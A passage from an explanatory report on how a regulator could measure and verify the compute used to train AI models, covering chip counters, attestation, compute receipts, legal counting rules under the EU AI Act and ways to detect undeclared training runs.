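| Nonzero weights only, if half the weights are zero | 4.5 × 10^25 | No |
| The formula, 6 × weights × tokens | 9.0 × 10^25 | No |
| The formula, plus the extra work for long texts | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| The formula, plus 12% padding | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The formula, plus an abandoned attempt one-fifth as long | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes |
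| The formula, plus full recomputation | 1.20 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The 8.32 multiplier from *Deep Ignorance* | 1.25 × 10^26 | Yes |

The adjustment for long texts is based on Llama 3.1. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for that model, but it omits the work of comparing each token with the others around it. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more. Together, the adjustments for long texts, 3% padding and 1% repeated work would bring the example to almost exactly 10^26 FLOP.

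The EU's rules let a developer deduct recomputation from its operation count, but the meter can't check the deduction. If a chip-level count came to 1.3 × 10^26 operations and the developer said a quarter of them were recomputation, 9.75 × 10^25 would remain. The claim would be plausible, since full recomputation accounts for two of every eight operations, but the regulator would have to look at the training code to verify it.

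A law that relied on meters would work better if it counted every operation the chips performed for a run, including padding and recomputation, because developers would have fewer deductions to argue about. The total would somewhat overstate the computation the model itself required, but legislators could raise the threshold to compensate.

### Meters, code and chip-hours

A regulator has three practical ways to total the operations: use counts from the chip, work out the number from the code the chip ran, or multiply chip-hours by peak speed and utilization.

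| Method | What it needs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from the chip | Tensor-core activity, clock speed and number format | Within 2 percentage points of utilization in controlled tests, after correcting for padding; 6.2 points on average in real jobs |
| Executed code | The programs that ran on the chip, or the model's design | Close to zero in the best case; about threefold when the formula doesn't fit the model |
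| Chip-hours and utilization | Number of chips, running time, peak speed and an average utilization | Usually within twofold of the formula |

The best evidence on chip counters comes from Pedersen and colleagues, who compared their method with the utilization that the training software reported for 608 jobs on H100s. The two figures differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, which is an error of about a quarter because average utilization was only 25%. The counters did much better on the big jobs that a regulator cares about. In groups of jobs that used 768 chips or more, the average difference was between 0.3 and 4.1 points, or roughly 2–12% of the operations. On the 6,144-chip run, the two figures agreed to within a point. These comparisons did not test the counters against somebody trying to fool them.

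Software errors also caused some of those differences. One job on 288 chips appeared to be among the most efficient in the fleet because the software reported 54% utilization, while the counters showed 26%. The software counted operations as if parts of the model used much larger matrices than they did, which inflated its count about threefold. After the correction, reported utilization fell to 18%. In another job, the software reported 26% and the counters showed 34%, because the software had left out recomputation.

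Inspecting the code a chip actually ran can give an almost perfect count of its operations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists scanning kernels, the small programs that run on a chip, as one way to obtain this count. NVIDIA's fastest matrix kernels include their tile sizes in their names, so Pedersen and colleagues could predict the number of operations in a multiplication to within 1,000. For two other families of kernel, they would have had to inspect the program while it ran. Scanning also exposes the developer's software, which may be a trade secret, to whoever does the scanning.

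Chip-hours are the easiest to check, since invoices and equipment records show how many chips a company had and for how long. Utilization is less certain, and Erben and colleagues put it at 20–60% for language models. If the 9 × 10^25 run actually had 40% utilization and the regulator knew only the chip-hours, its estimate could range from 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.35 × 10^26. Better information narrows the range. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, estimates from hardware and from the formula differed by a factor of about 1.4.

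### What to ask of a cooperative developer

The counters already on a developer's chips are good enough if the developer is trying to report correctly. The European Commission accepts any method whose result the developer believes to be accurate within 30%, and the counters met that standard on large jobs. Ansari also favors them for near-term domestic regulation where companies cooperate. The developer could save the readings throughout the run, record which number formats it used, and submit the total with its chip-hours and the result of the formula. A large gap between the figures would usually mean that one of them is wrong, as it did at NVIDIA.

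It is less clear how large a gap should worry the regulator. Erben and colleagues propose treating two estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That seems far too generous, since they report that the two methods rarely differ by more than a factor of two. A developer could divide one of its figures by five and still pass. They also propose combining the estimates with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that leans toward the lower number. Estimates of 7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 have an ordinary average of 1.05 × 10^26, over the threshold, but a harmonic mean of 9.3 × 10^25, under it. The regulator would be safer asking for an explanation whenever the gap exceeds a factor of two or the estimates fall on different sides of the threshold.

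Even a developer that wants to comply may be tempted to remove operations from the log or claim a generous deduction if its training run slightly exceeds 10^26 operations. A secure meter would protect the log, but it would not prevent a generous deduction, because the correct deduction depends on what the operations were for.

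## How can a regulator know that a chip's report is true?

Suppose a developer's chips had secure meters and the developer sent the regulator a file with one reading per chip. The regulator would need to check that each reading came from a real chip running unmodified firmware, since anyone could make up the numbers. It could do this through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity, firmware or measurements that an outsider can check. NVIDIA's AI chips have been able to produce such statements since the H100, but the statements cover the chip's firmware and settings, not how many operations it performed. Even with that count added, they would not cover chips that didn't report or show which model the reporting chips were training.

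### Attestation in six steps

Attestation relies on digital signatures. The chip signs a message with a private key that never leaves the chip, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody changes a single digit of the message, the check fails.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how most of this happens on an H100. NVIDIA publishes few details, so they combined its patents and open-source drivers with messages they intercepted on a working server. With the regulator as the verifier, the steps would be:

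1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on the chip and issues a certificate for it. Only a small security processor on the chip can read the key. This stops a developer from simulating chips in software or passing one chip off as another.
2. When the chip starts, permanent code checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on. This process, secure boot, keeps a developer from loading its own firmware that counts only half the operations.
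3. The chip computes a hash of each important piece of firmware and of its settings. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Secure boot alone could accept an old version that NVIDIA signed before discovering a flaw in it, and the hashes show which version is running.
4. The regulator sends a long random number that it has never used before, and the chip must include it in the reply. The developer therefore can't resend a reading from last month, when the total was lower. Ansari describes the same kind of exchange for checking a chip's location.
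5. The chip signs the reply with a key derived from its fused secret and its firmware hashes. The reply passes through the developer's computers on its way out, but nobody there can alter it without breaking the signature.
6. The regulator follows a chain of five certificates from the chip up to NVIDIA, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's list of approved values. This exposes counterfeit chips, outdated firmware and keys that NVIDIA knows have leaked.

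The regulator has to run the final check on its own computer, because a "pass" from the developer's machine would prove nothing to it. Cloud customers can run the checking software inside the machine they rent if they only want to reassure themselves.

NVIDIA is the root of trust. If it lost control of its signing keys, or signed firmware that undercounted, every later check would still pass, even if the report were false. This seems an acceptable risk for domestic regulation, because NVIDIA is a separate company with much to lose and little to gain from one customer's false report. The regulator could use a checking service other than NVIDIA's, such as Intel's, which checks NVIDIA's GPUs together with the protected part of the CPU they work with (Intel, 2026). Any such service would still depend on NVIDIA's certificates.

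### What a signature would catch

To report compute, the chip would have to include its meter's total in the signed reply. NVIDIA would need to write firmware for this. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a secure meter and a small cryptographic module, which does little more than store keys and sign data, might be enough. They also point out that such a module gives no protection against false input. If the developer can interfere with the wire between the meter and the module, it can get a valid signature on a false number.

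In the earlier example, a developer trained a model on 100,000 chips and reported only a fifth of the compute. If the chips signed their totals, it could try several things:

| What the developer tries | Result of the regulator's check |
|---|---|
| Edit the readings | The signatures are invalid |
| Send last month's readings | The random number is wrong |
| Install firmware that undercounts | The chip doesn't start, or its hashes aren't on the approved list |
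| Send readings from only 20,000 chips | 20,000 valid signatures |
| Send every reading, but say that 80,000 chips were serving customers | 100,000 valid signatures |

A developer could leave 80,000 chips out of its report undetected unless the regulator knows which chips it has. NVIDIA's certificates show that NVIDIA made a chip, but not who has it now. O'Gara and colleagues propose a registry that stores each chip's public key, so that the regulator can check signatures against an ownership record. The regulator could then send a challenge to every chip registered to the developer and ask about any that didn't respond. An idle chip couldn't respond in place of a busy one, because each has its own key.

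The claim about serving customers is harder to test, because every number in the report is true. Attestation can help a little, since it can also cover the software that uses the chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the CPU signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch and the GPU signs its own report. If the regulator had the hash of the developer's training software, it could tell which machines had loaded that software at launch. But researchers often change training code, and each change produces a new hash. The same program can also train many different models.

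Even if a verifier can trust the system software, it needs a way to establish what code a job ran and which model and data it used, when the operator may be disguising them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the unsolved research problems, but it considers rival states. Under domestic licensing, a company would need its own engineers to build and maintain the disguise, and any of them could report it.

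### Confidential computing protects the wrong party

NVIDIA built attestation into its AI chips for confidential computing, which prevents a machine's operator from reading or altering a program that a customer runs on it. On the H100, this requires a CPU with similar protection. The system encrypts data passing between the CPU and the GPU and blocks the operator's access to most of the GPU's memory and controls. The customer checks the attestation before sending anything valuable. In one arrangement NVIDIA describes, the AI model is encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only after the check succeeds.

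Confidential computing is designed to let a customer check on its cloud company, but a regulator needs to check on the customer. If a developer rents its chips, confidential computing hides the work from the cloud company, which might otherwise have noticed a large training run. NVIDIA now offers AI labs a version for whole dedicated servers, Confidential Bare-Metal, in which the labs operate and verify the environment themselves and the cloud company stays outside it. The cloud company still knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, but not what they were used for. A developer that owns its chips is both operator and customer, so the protection doesn't restrict it much.

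*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that full confidential mode disables the performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the customer's program is doing. A separate mode for software developers leaves the counters on. So a regulator can't just require developers to switch on confidential computing and send in their operation counts. NVIDIA would have to let the chip release a signed total while keeping the detailed readings private. That looks like a reasonable compromise, since one number a day reveals far less than counters read many times a second.

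Outsiders also have trouble checking how well the protection works. After turning on confidential mode, Gu and colleagues could still read 1,042 of the roughly 4 million locations they tried in the H100's control registers, and NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do. They also found that the machine's operator could interfere with the queue of commands to the GPU's control processor. The operator couldn't read or change the commands' contents, but might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. A regulator can limit the damage from dropped commands by treating a missing answer as a failed check.

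### From one chip to a rack

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work across several of them, and concluded that it suited single-GPU tasks better than frontier training. That was already out of date. NVIDIA's documents describe protected groups of up to 8 GPUs on the H100 and Blackwell, and 72 on Vera Rubin:

| Chip and mode | Largest protected group | Links between GPUs | Groups in a fleet of 100,000 |
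|---|---|---|---|
| H100, single-GPU mode | 1 GPU | None | 100,000 |
| H100, Protected PCIe mode | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Unencrypted | 12,500 |
| Blackwell | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | 12,500 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Within the protected group | About 1,400 |

NVIDIA says that attestation in the eight-GPU H100 mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs. The Vera Rubin system extends protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA says confidential computing runs at up to 98% of normal speed, so a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose the equivalent of at least 2,000 chips' work.

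The example frontier training run would take about 350 Vera Rubin racks if it used 16-bit numbers, and the regulator would need some way to connect their reports. Even treating one rack as a single trusted system is difficult. In a June conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed open problems including how to bind separate components together so that nobody can swap one out or relay its answers from elsewhere.

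Adding up operations doesn't require protected groups, though, because each chip can sign its own total and the regulator can add up 100,000 numbers on a laptop. Group attestation would mainly help show which chips were wired together and so could have worked on the same model. The missing multi-GPU support that worried Ansari matters a great deal for keeping a training run secret from a cloud company, but much less for counting its operations.

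NVIDIA released a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence in May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026). It is the closest thing to a regulator's routine check. The chips' owner installs a small program on each machine. Every day, or whenever the owner asks, the program collects signed evidence from the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA, which checks it against the approved values and returns a pass or fail. The owner can download a report on the whole fleet. According to NVIDIA, the service monitors H100s but attests only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

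A regulator could ask to receive the same evidence directly. This would show that the chips were genuine and up to date, which is useful for keeping a registry current. The service also measures how busy the chips are, but it does so through a program on the owner's machine, so these readings are no harder to falsify than the log files a developer could submit today. NVIDIA made the service optional, so the owner also decides where to install the program.

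Google and Amazon design their own AI chips (TPUs and Trainium, respectively). CNAS reports that Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. These mechanisms protect Google against intruders, but they would give a regulator less assurance. When Google trains a Gemini model on TPUs, it files the report on chips it designed, controls the firmware and decides which hashes to approve. An independent auditor would have to examine the firmware, and the regulator would need its own copy of the approved hashes. Amazon rents Trainium chips to outside developers such as Anthropic, so the chip designer and the developer are different companies, although Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic.

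### Proving that the license came first

A licensing regulator has to know how many operations took place and when. An ordinary computer clock is poor evidence of the time, because the machine's owner can set it to any date.

The regulator can use its own clock to date a chip's records, even if the chip has no clock. If a signed record contains a random number that the regulator issued on Monday, and the regulator receives the record on Tuesday, the chip must have produced it between those two times. By issuing a new number every day, the regulator can date every chip's total to within about a day. That is precise enough for a license or for the 60- to 90-day waiting period in Amodei's outline.

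O'Gara and colleagues propose a protected clock on the chip. It would have to keep time when the machine loses power and withstand attempts to slow it down, for example by changing the temperature or power supply. They want it mainly so that licenses can expire on a set date, which would stop developers from collecting licenses and using them all at once. The clock would also help if chips were out of contact for weeks. A developer whose data centers are online doesn't need one just to prove dates to a regulator. Daily challenges are cheaper and don't depend on a clock in the developer's possession.

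Suppose a developer secretly starts a 100-day run on February 19, and the regulator grants the license on March 1. That day, each chip signs its current total of operations together with a random number from the license. The signed total separates operations done before the license from those done after it. The full run takes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations per chip, but only 3.1 × 10^21 of them come after March 1. The regulator probably wouldn't notice that a tenth is missing, because its estimate of how many operations the run needs is less accurate than that.

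The regulator would do better to ask about February. The signed totals show that each chip performed about 3.5 × 10^20 operations in the ten days before the license. A trusted date lets the regulator ask about those ten days in particular, but it doesn't show which job the chips were doing. The developer has to say what the operations were for. If it says they served customers, the regulator could compare that answer with customer traffic for those days.

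### Finding missing log entries

Totals don't show which job a chip was doing, so a regulator would also want a log with an entry for each hour or each job. The developer could delete entries it wanted to hide. To make deletions detectable, the chip can number the entries in order and sign each one. If the numbers jump from 411 to 413, the regulator knows that an entry is missing. Each entry can also contain a hash of the previous one, which links the entries in their original order.

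The developer might instead hold back the latest entries, which would leave no visible jump in the numbering. The regulator can detect this by having the chip include its current entry number in its reply to each challenge. If the chip's current entry number is 500 and the log ends at 460, 40 entries are missing.

The numbering has to survive a loss of power, or the developer could reset the count by switching the machine off. For rare events, such as activating a license, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip could burn a tiny fuse each time, which software can't undo. They would also give each license a number showing how many came before it, so that the chip could detect an attempt to use a license twice or out of order.

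A regulator can also compare the chip's running total of operations with its log. If the total rises by 2.4 × 10^20 operations in a week but that week's log entries add up to only 0.9 × 10^20, the log is missing 1.5 × 10^20 operations, or a little over four days of work at 40% utilization. This comparison would expose missing work even if the chip never wrote an entry for it.

Some gaps will be accidental, because hardware in large clusters fails often and a crash can destroy an entry before the chip saves it. These gaps should be short and scattered across the cluster. If thousands of chips were missing entries for the same four days, the regulator would have good reason to investigate.

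Numbered entries do not help when a chip stops reporting altogether. A developer could declare a working chip dead and keep using it. With so many real failures, a few thousand false ones might not stand out. An inspector could ask to see the dead chips and compare their serial numbers with the registry, and warranty records would show which chips the manufacturer had replaced.

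## How are the counts of many chips added up for one model?

A regulator can add up the signed totals from every chip, but the sum covers everything the chips did, while a compute threshold applies only to the operations that went into one model. A large developer uses the same chips to train models, answer customers' requests and run experiments. In the earlier example, the developer could therefore claim that only a fifth of its 100,000 chips' work went into the new model, and the regulator couldn't disprove this from the signed totals.

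A record of which chips' results went into which others would separate the chips that train a model from those that answer customers' requests. Chips that train a model together keep exchanging intermediate results, whereas a chip that answers requests needs a copy of the finished weights but normally sends nothing back to the training run. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed such a record in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Petrie and Aarne described a counting scheme in a companion report, though it is still only a sketch. They were thinking mainly of agreements between rival states.

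### Guarantee processors and compute receipts

A guarantee processor is a small second processor that sits between an AI chip and the outside world and takes no part in the training. In the version relevant here, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor, and a sealed enclosure protects both the chip and the processor. The guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations, using the chip's performance counters or another imperfect method of measuring a single chip, and attaches a record to everything the chip sends out.

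This record is a compute receipt. When a chip sends an intermediate result, such as a proposed adjustment to the weights, the receipt lists how many operations went into it and which chips performed them. Cryptography lets the next guarantee processor confirm that the receipt came from a genuine device and that nobody changed it on the way. The next chip adds its own operations to the receipt and passes it on. Tracing the receipts back from a finished model should lead to its random starting weights. If they lead back only to an already trained model, some of the operations are missing from the count.

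The regulator doesn't have to see all of this detail. Petrie and colleagues describe how guarantee processors could combine receipts for the number of operations each chip contributed into one receipt for the total, and then into a statement that the total is below some limit. A developer could then prove that a model stayed below 10^26 FLOP without revealing the exact figure.

The best position for the guarantee processor depends on how much traffic it can handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes with neighboring GPUs and 128 gigabytes over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's own. They favor building the guarantee processor into the network card, partly because companies other than the chip's designer could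 make it. Data that passes directly between GPUs in the same server doesn't go through the network card, though, so the whole server would have to appear on receipts as a single source. Ansari considers it an open engineering question how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

### Counting across four chips

Petrie and Aarne's procedure has four steps:

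1. Every chip switches off for long enough to clear its memory, so that no earlier result remains on it.
2. When the chip restarts, its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor puts its whole log in front of the data. The log lists every session that has contributed so far, with a count for each.
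4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new sessions to its own log. For a session already on the list, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The total behind a result is the sum of the counts in its log.

Suppose chips A, B and C train a small model, and chip D uses it to answer customers. The counts below are in units of 10^20 FLOP, which an H100 performs in about three days at 40% utilization.

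| What happens | Log on the receiving chip | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 5 and sends its result to B, which has performed 3 | A 5, B 3 | 8 |
| B performs 2 more and sends its result to A, which has now performed 6 | A 6, B 5 | 11 |
| A sends its result to C, which has performed 4 and now finishes the model | A 6, B 5, C 4 | 15 |
| C sends the finished weights to D, which performs 7 for customers | A 6, B 5, C 4, D 7 | 22 |

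The model's total is 15. D's work isn't part of it, because D sent nothing back to the other three.

The separate counts prevent double counting. If each chip kept a single running tally, B would add A's 5 to its own 5 and send back 10. A would then add 10 to its own 6 and get 16, although the two chips had performed only 11 between them. In a real run, two chips that each added the other's tally at every exchange would double their totals each time, and after ten exchanges the totals would be hundreds of times too high.

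The log gives an upper limit on the operations behind a result, because it includes everything a chip did before sending data, whether or not that work contributed to the result. If D stopped serving customers and joined the training run without restarting, the model's total would include D's 7 units. A developer can avoid this by restarting chips when it moves them between jobs.

A chip may also keep computing while it sends a long stream of data, so the count at the start of the stream could be out of date by the end. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor add an allowance to the count in advance and stop the stream if the chip exceeds it. This makes the total slightly too high, but the error doesn't accumulate, because later chips keep the highest count for each session rather than adding the counts together.

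Each log entry takes 28 bytes, with 16 for the session number and 12 for the count. Petrie and Aarne put the log for a million chips at roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training. For 100,000 chips it would be 2.8 megabytes. A log of that size could still slow down chips that exchange many small messages, but treating each 72-chip rack as one source would shrink it to about 39 kilobytes. A record of every program the 100,000 chips ran would grow by about a gigabyte a second.

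### Data that arrives without a receipt

Training data comes from outside the system and has no receipt. A developer could exploit this by saving a half-trained model, calling the file training data, and loading it into a "new" run whose log starts at zero.

To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would have the guarantee processor log the hash and size of all outside data. An auditor could later confirm having inspected data with the same hash and found that people had produced it, perhaps by checking random samples and their sources. Small amounts of data could enter without explanation, as long as the log kept a running total.

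Sampling the incoming data would work well for detecting a hidden model. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte in 16-bit numbers, and 30 trillion tokens of training text take up around 100 terabytes. The hidden model would therefore be about 1% of the incoming data, and an auditor who opened 500 randomly chosen pieces would have less than a 1% chance of missing it, because weights don't look like text. An honest run doesn't need to load its starting weights, because the chips can generate random ones from a short number.

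Petrie and Aarne's other option is a delay, in which the auditor confirms that the data's hash existed some months earlier, without inspecting the data itself. If the chips stopped every run at 10^26 FLOP and outside data had to be three months old, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27. That may suit a treaty that limits compute, but it makes less sense for domestic reporting, where the regulator can ask what the data was.

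Neither method works well on text that another AI model wrote. That text looks much like human writing, and its hash contains no information about the model that wrote it.

### The record that exposes the false split

In the 100,000-chip example, the log attached to the finished weights shows that the developer's report is false. It lists 100,000 sessions and a total of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, because all the chips contributed to the weights. If 80,000 of the chips had been serving customers, as the developer claimed, the log would list only 20,000 sessions and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer can't delete the other 80,000 entries without invalidating the receipt.

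It could submit the log of a smaller model instead. The regulator should therefore ask for the hash of the weights that customers use and check that the log belongs to those weights. The serving chips can help, because each received the training log along with the weights, as D did in the small example.

The log would also expose a more plausible lie, in which the developer passes off reinforcement learning as answering customers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many practice answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Producing practice answers is nearly the same work for a chip as answering customers, so a regulator who examined only the type of work might believe the 80% claim. But practice answers go back into the training run, so the chips that produced them would appear in its log.

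Petrie and Aarne also raise the possibility that a developer could present one large run as several unrelated ones. The same 100,000 chips could do five 20-day runs, each using 7 × 10^25 FLOP and starting from the weights the previous run produced. If the weights keep their log, the second run's count starts at 7 × 10^25 and ends at 1.4 × 10^26, over the threshold. If the weights arrive without the log, they appear as a terabyte of unexplained outside data.

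Models made of several modules, each a network that handles certain kinds of input, are harder to deal with because a developer could train the modules separately without any exchange of data. Training five modules this way would produce five logs of 7 × 10^25 FLOP each, with nothing to show that the developer planned to join them afterward. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring basic information about each training run, including the model's purpose, so that a regulator could notice many similar runs at the same time.

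### Which operations does the law count?

A perfect log covers everything that could have influenced the weights, but a law may count less than that, so the log alone doesn't determine the legal total. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a definition of training compute that is close to what the log covers. The definition includes any computation whose result could have changed the model, going back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. A chip can't detect whether a person made such a change.

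A model's total under the EU AI Act includes work meant to improve the model before its release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that AI models produce). The European Commission has issued new guidance on general-purpose AI since its July 2025 guidelines, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A wrong total can now be expensive because, since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

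In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) were more worried that developers would shift work into whatever the rules didn't count. They propose counting all the compute used to develop the final system, including multiplications by zero and recomputed steps, with a few exceptions.

| Work | European Commission, July 2025 | Casper and colleagues |
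|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Training a larger teacher model | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts |
| Generating public synthetic data | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, with a possible exception for the developer's own recent releases |
| Training a model that scores answers | Doesn't count | Counts |
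| Failed experiments and abandoned branches | Don't count | Count, though basic research is a gray area |
| Training weights taken from another model | Counts | Counts, unless the weights were openly available |

The rules on distillation can change the total most. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher model that it doesn't release. The teacher has a trillion weights and generates 5 trillion tokens of training text, which takes about 10^25 FLOP at two operations per weight per token. The developer then uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a smaller model on that text. Under the Commission's rules, the smaller model's total is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes generating the text but not training the teacher. Under Casper and colleagues' principles, the teacher's training also counts, so the total is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

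The Commission's final guidelines exclude teacher models, though Casper and colleagues describe the draft as counting them. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the compute for a stronger model that it had partly learned from. Erben and colleagues would also exclude the training of a teacher that the developer no longer changes, pointing out that it is hard to work out what a helper model's training contributes to another model. This is a fair objection to adding the two totals together, but the developer could still be required to list the teacher's compute on a separate line. The regulator would then at least know that the small model had learned from a much larger one.

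A developer can also buy a teacher model's answers from another company. It then has no receipt for the compute used to produce them and doesn't know how much that was, but it does have an invoice showing what it paid. Partly for this reason, Casper and colleagues recommend a cost threshold alongside the compute threshold, with either one enough to trigger the legal duties.

Producing synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten, and counts the compute for all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so if the samples are equally long, generating all 100 takes 200 units of compute and training on the chosen ten takes 60. The usual formula would count only the 60. Erben and colleagues describe a more extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, which learned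 the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. They would include both parts, because the moves depended on the state of the model at the time.

Because public data is exempt, a developer could publish its synthetic data shortly before training on it and leave the compute used to generate it out of the total. Casper and colleagues anticipate this problem for open resources in general, and suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer released in the six months before development began.

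Fine-tuning is easy to count, but a small amount can greatly improve a model. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 2% more compute raised a small model's score on a standard math test from 45% to 68%. Fine-tuning by the original developer counts toward the total. Another company that fine-tunes the model normally becomes responsible for the changed version under EU rules only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For an original run of 10^26 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous with far less.

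The Commission excludes abandoned runs from a model's total, but the log leaves them out only if the developer restarts its chips when it goes back to an earlier copy of the model. A legal total shouldn't depend on a restart, so a regulator using receipts would have to require developers to list abandoned branches separately.

The rules also differ for the five modules described above. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined weights, which gives 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest module, which gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP. They acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide compute but have seen no sign of the practice becoming common, though a rule that cuts the count fivefold might well encourage it. For models merged by averaging their weights, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute from each model's separate training and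 count any shared starting model once, as the log does automatically.

Casper and colleagues' exemption for safety work would also need human judgment. Teaching a model to refuse criminal requests would be exempt if it didn't make the model more capable. The developer would have to justify this in a report that auditors could check. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training often improves a model in other ways.

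### Matching job records to chip totals

A cooperative developer could produce a total for each model without guarantee processors. Large clusters run a job scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs and records who started each job, on which chips, and when it began and ended. The regulator could combine these records with signed totals from the chips' meters:

1. Each chip signs its running total whenever a job starts or stops on it.
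2. The developer keeps the scheduler's records and sends the regulator a hash of them every day.
3. For each job, the developer subtracts the starting totals from the final ones and adds up the differences.
4. The regulator checks that all the jobs together account for all the operations the chips performed.
5. The developer lists the jobs that went into the model and explains why it left out the others.

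Petrie and colleagues propose a check like the fourth step, called compute accounting, that uses receipts. Casper and colleagues' itemized report is a good template for the last step. It would describe each activity and its purpose, show the calculation, and justify any estimate or exemption. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asked for it. That is too lenient near a threshold, since leaving out 20% would reduce the count for a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

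This method would catch jobs missing from the records, wrong assumptions about utilization, and late stages of training that somebody forgot to include. The daily hashes would also make it hard to change the records afterward. If a developer found in May that its run slightly exceeded the threshold, it couldn't relabel a job from February, because the hash would no longer match.

The method would miss a job that was falsely labeled from the start. If the developer had registered 80,000 chips as serving customers on the first day, every total would match. The regulator would have to compare the label with other evidence. Over 100 days those chips performed about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a model with 500 billion weights to process 2.8 trillion tokens a day. If the label were true, the developer's invoices and usage records should show roughly that many tokens. Customer demand also usually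 rises and falls over the day, while a training run keeps its chips about equally busy day and night.

Signed totals of network traffic would be easy to add. Chips that serve customers work in fairly small groups and don't usually need to exchange large amounts of data with thousands of others. Heavy traffic among all 100,000 chips would therefore contradict the claimed split, although it wouldn't show how many operations went into the model. The regulator would have to allow for reinforcement learning, in which chips that generate answers exchange data with a training run.

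Job records also don't reliably show where a job's inputs came from. They might list five training jobs without showing that each later job started from the previous one's weights, or that a teacher model generated the training data. The developer would have to disclose these links, and an auditor could look for them in the training code and file records.

As a partial remedy, Petrie and Aarne describe extending the signed record of a machine's software to include the data loaded for a run. An auditor would compare this record with the developer's detailed logs. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing such products in 2025. The developer could still run other software without recording it, and a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine could probably defeat the protection. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think this approach may be enough for domestic regulation.

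If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's own records, including how it connected the chips, provide another check, because a false scheduler record would have to match them to go unnoticed. Erben and colleagues warn that a developer could split its work among several cloud companies, and that the check is less useful when the cloud company and the developer are closely linked or belong to the same firm.

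## How could a regulator find a large run that nobody declared?

If a developer never reports a training run, the regulator has no reported total to check and no model to ask about, so it has to find out who has enough chips for a large run and what those chips were doing. If AI chips kept a suitable record, inspecting about 100 chips out of a million would give a 95% chance of finding a run of 10^26 FLOP. No chip on sale keeps that record, which leaves the weaker evidence from cloud companies' bills, chip sales records and electricity meters. That evidence is probably enough to find a run by a large company with a product to sell, because such a company would struggle to keep a whole run secret and would have little reason to try.

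### Shavit's scheme

Most research on finding undeclared runs builds on the scheme that Shavit proposed in 2023. It works like this:

1. Governments keep a register of AI chips and their owners.
2. Each chip's firmware occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and stores a hash of them.
3. Inspectors pick registered chips at random and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner provides a training transcript, which is a record of the run that produced those weights.

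The weights can identify the run that produced them. Each chip often holds millions or billions of them, and training changes them at every step, so two different runs would practically never leave the same set on a chip. A developer that had hidden a run would have to hand over the real transcript, forge one or refuse to answer. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would.

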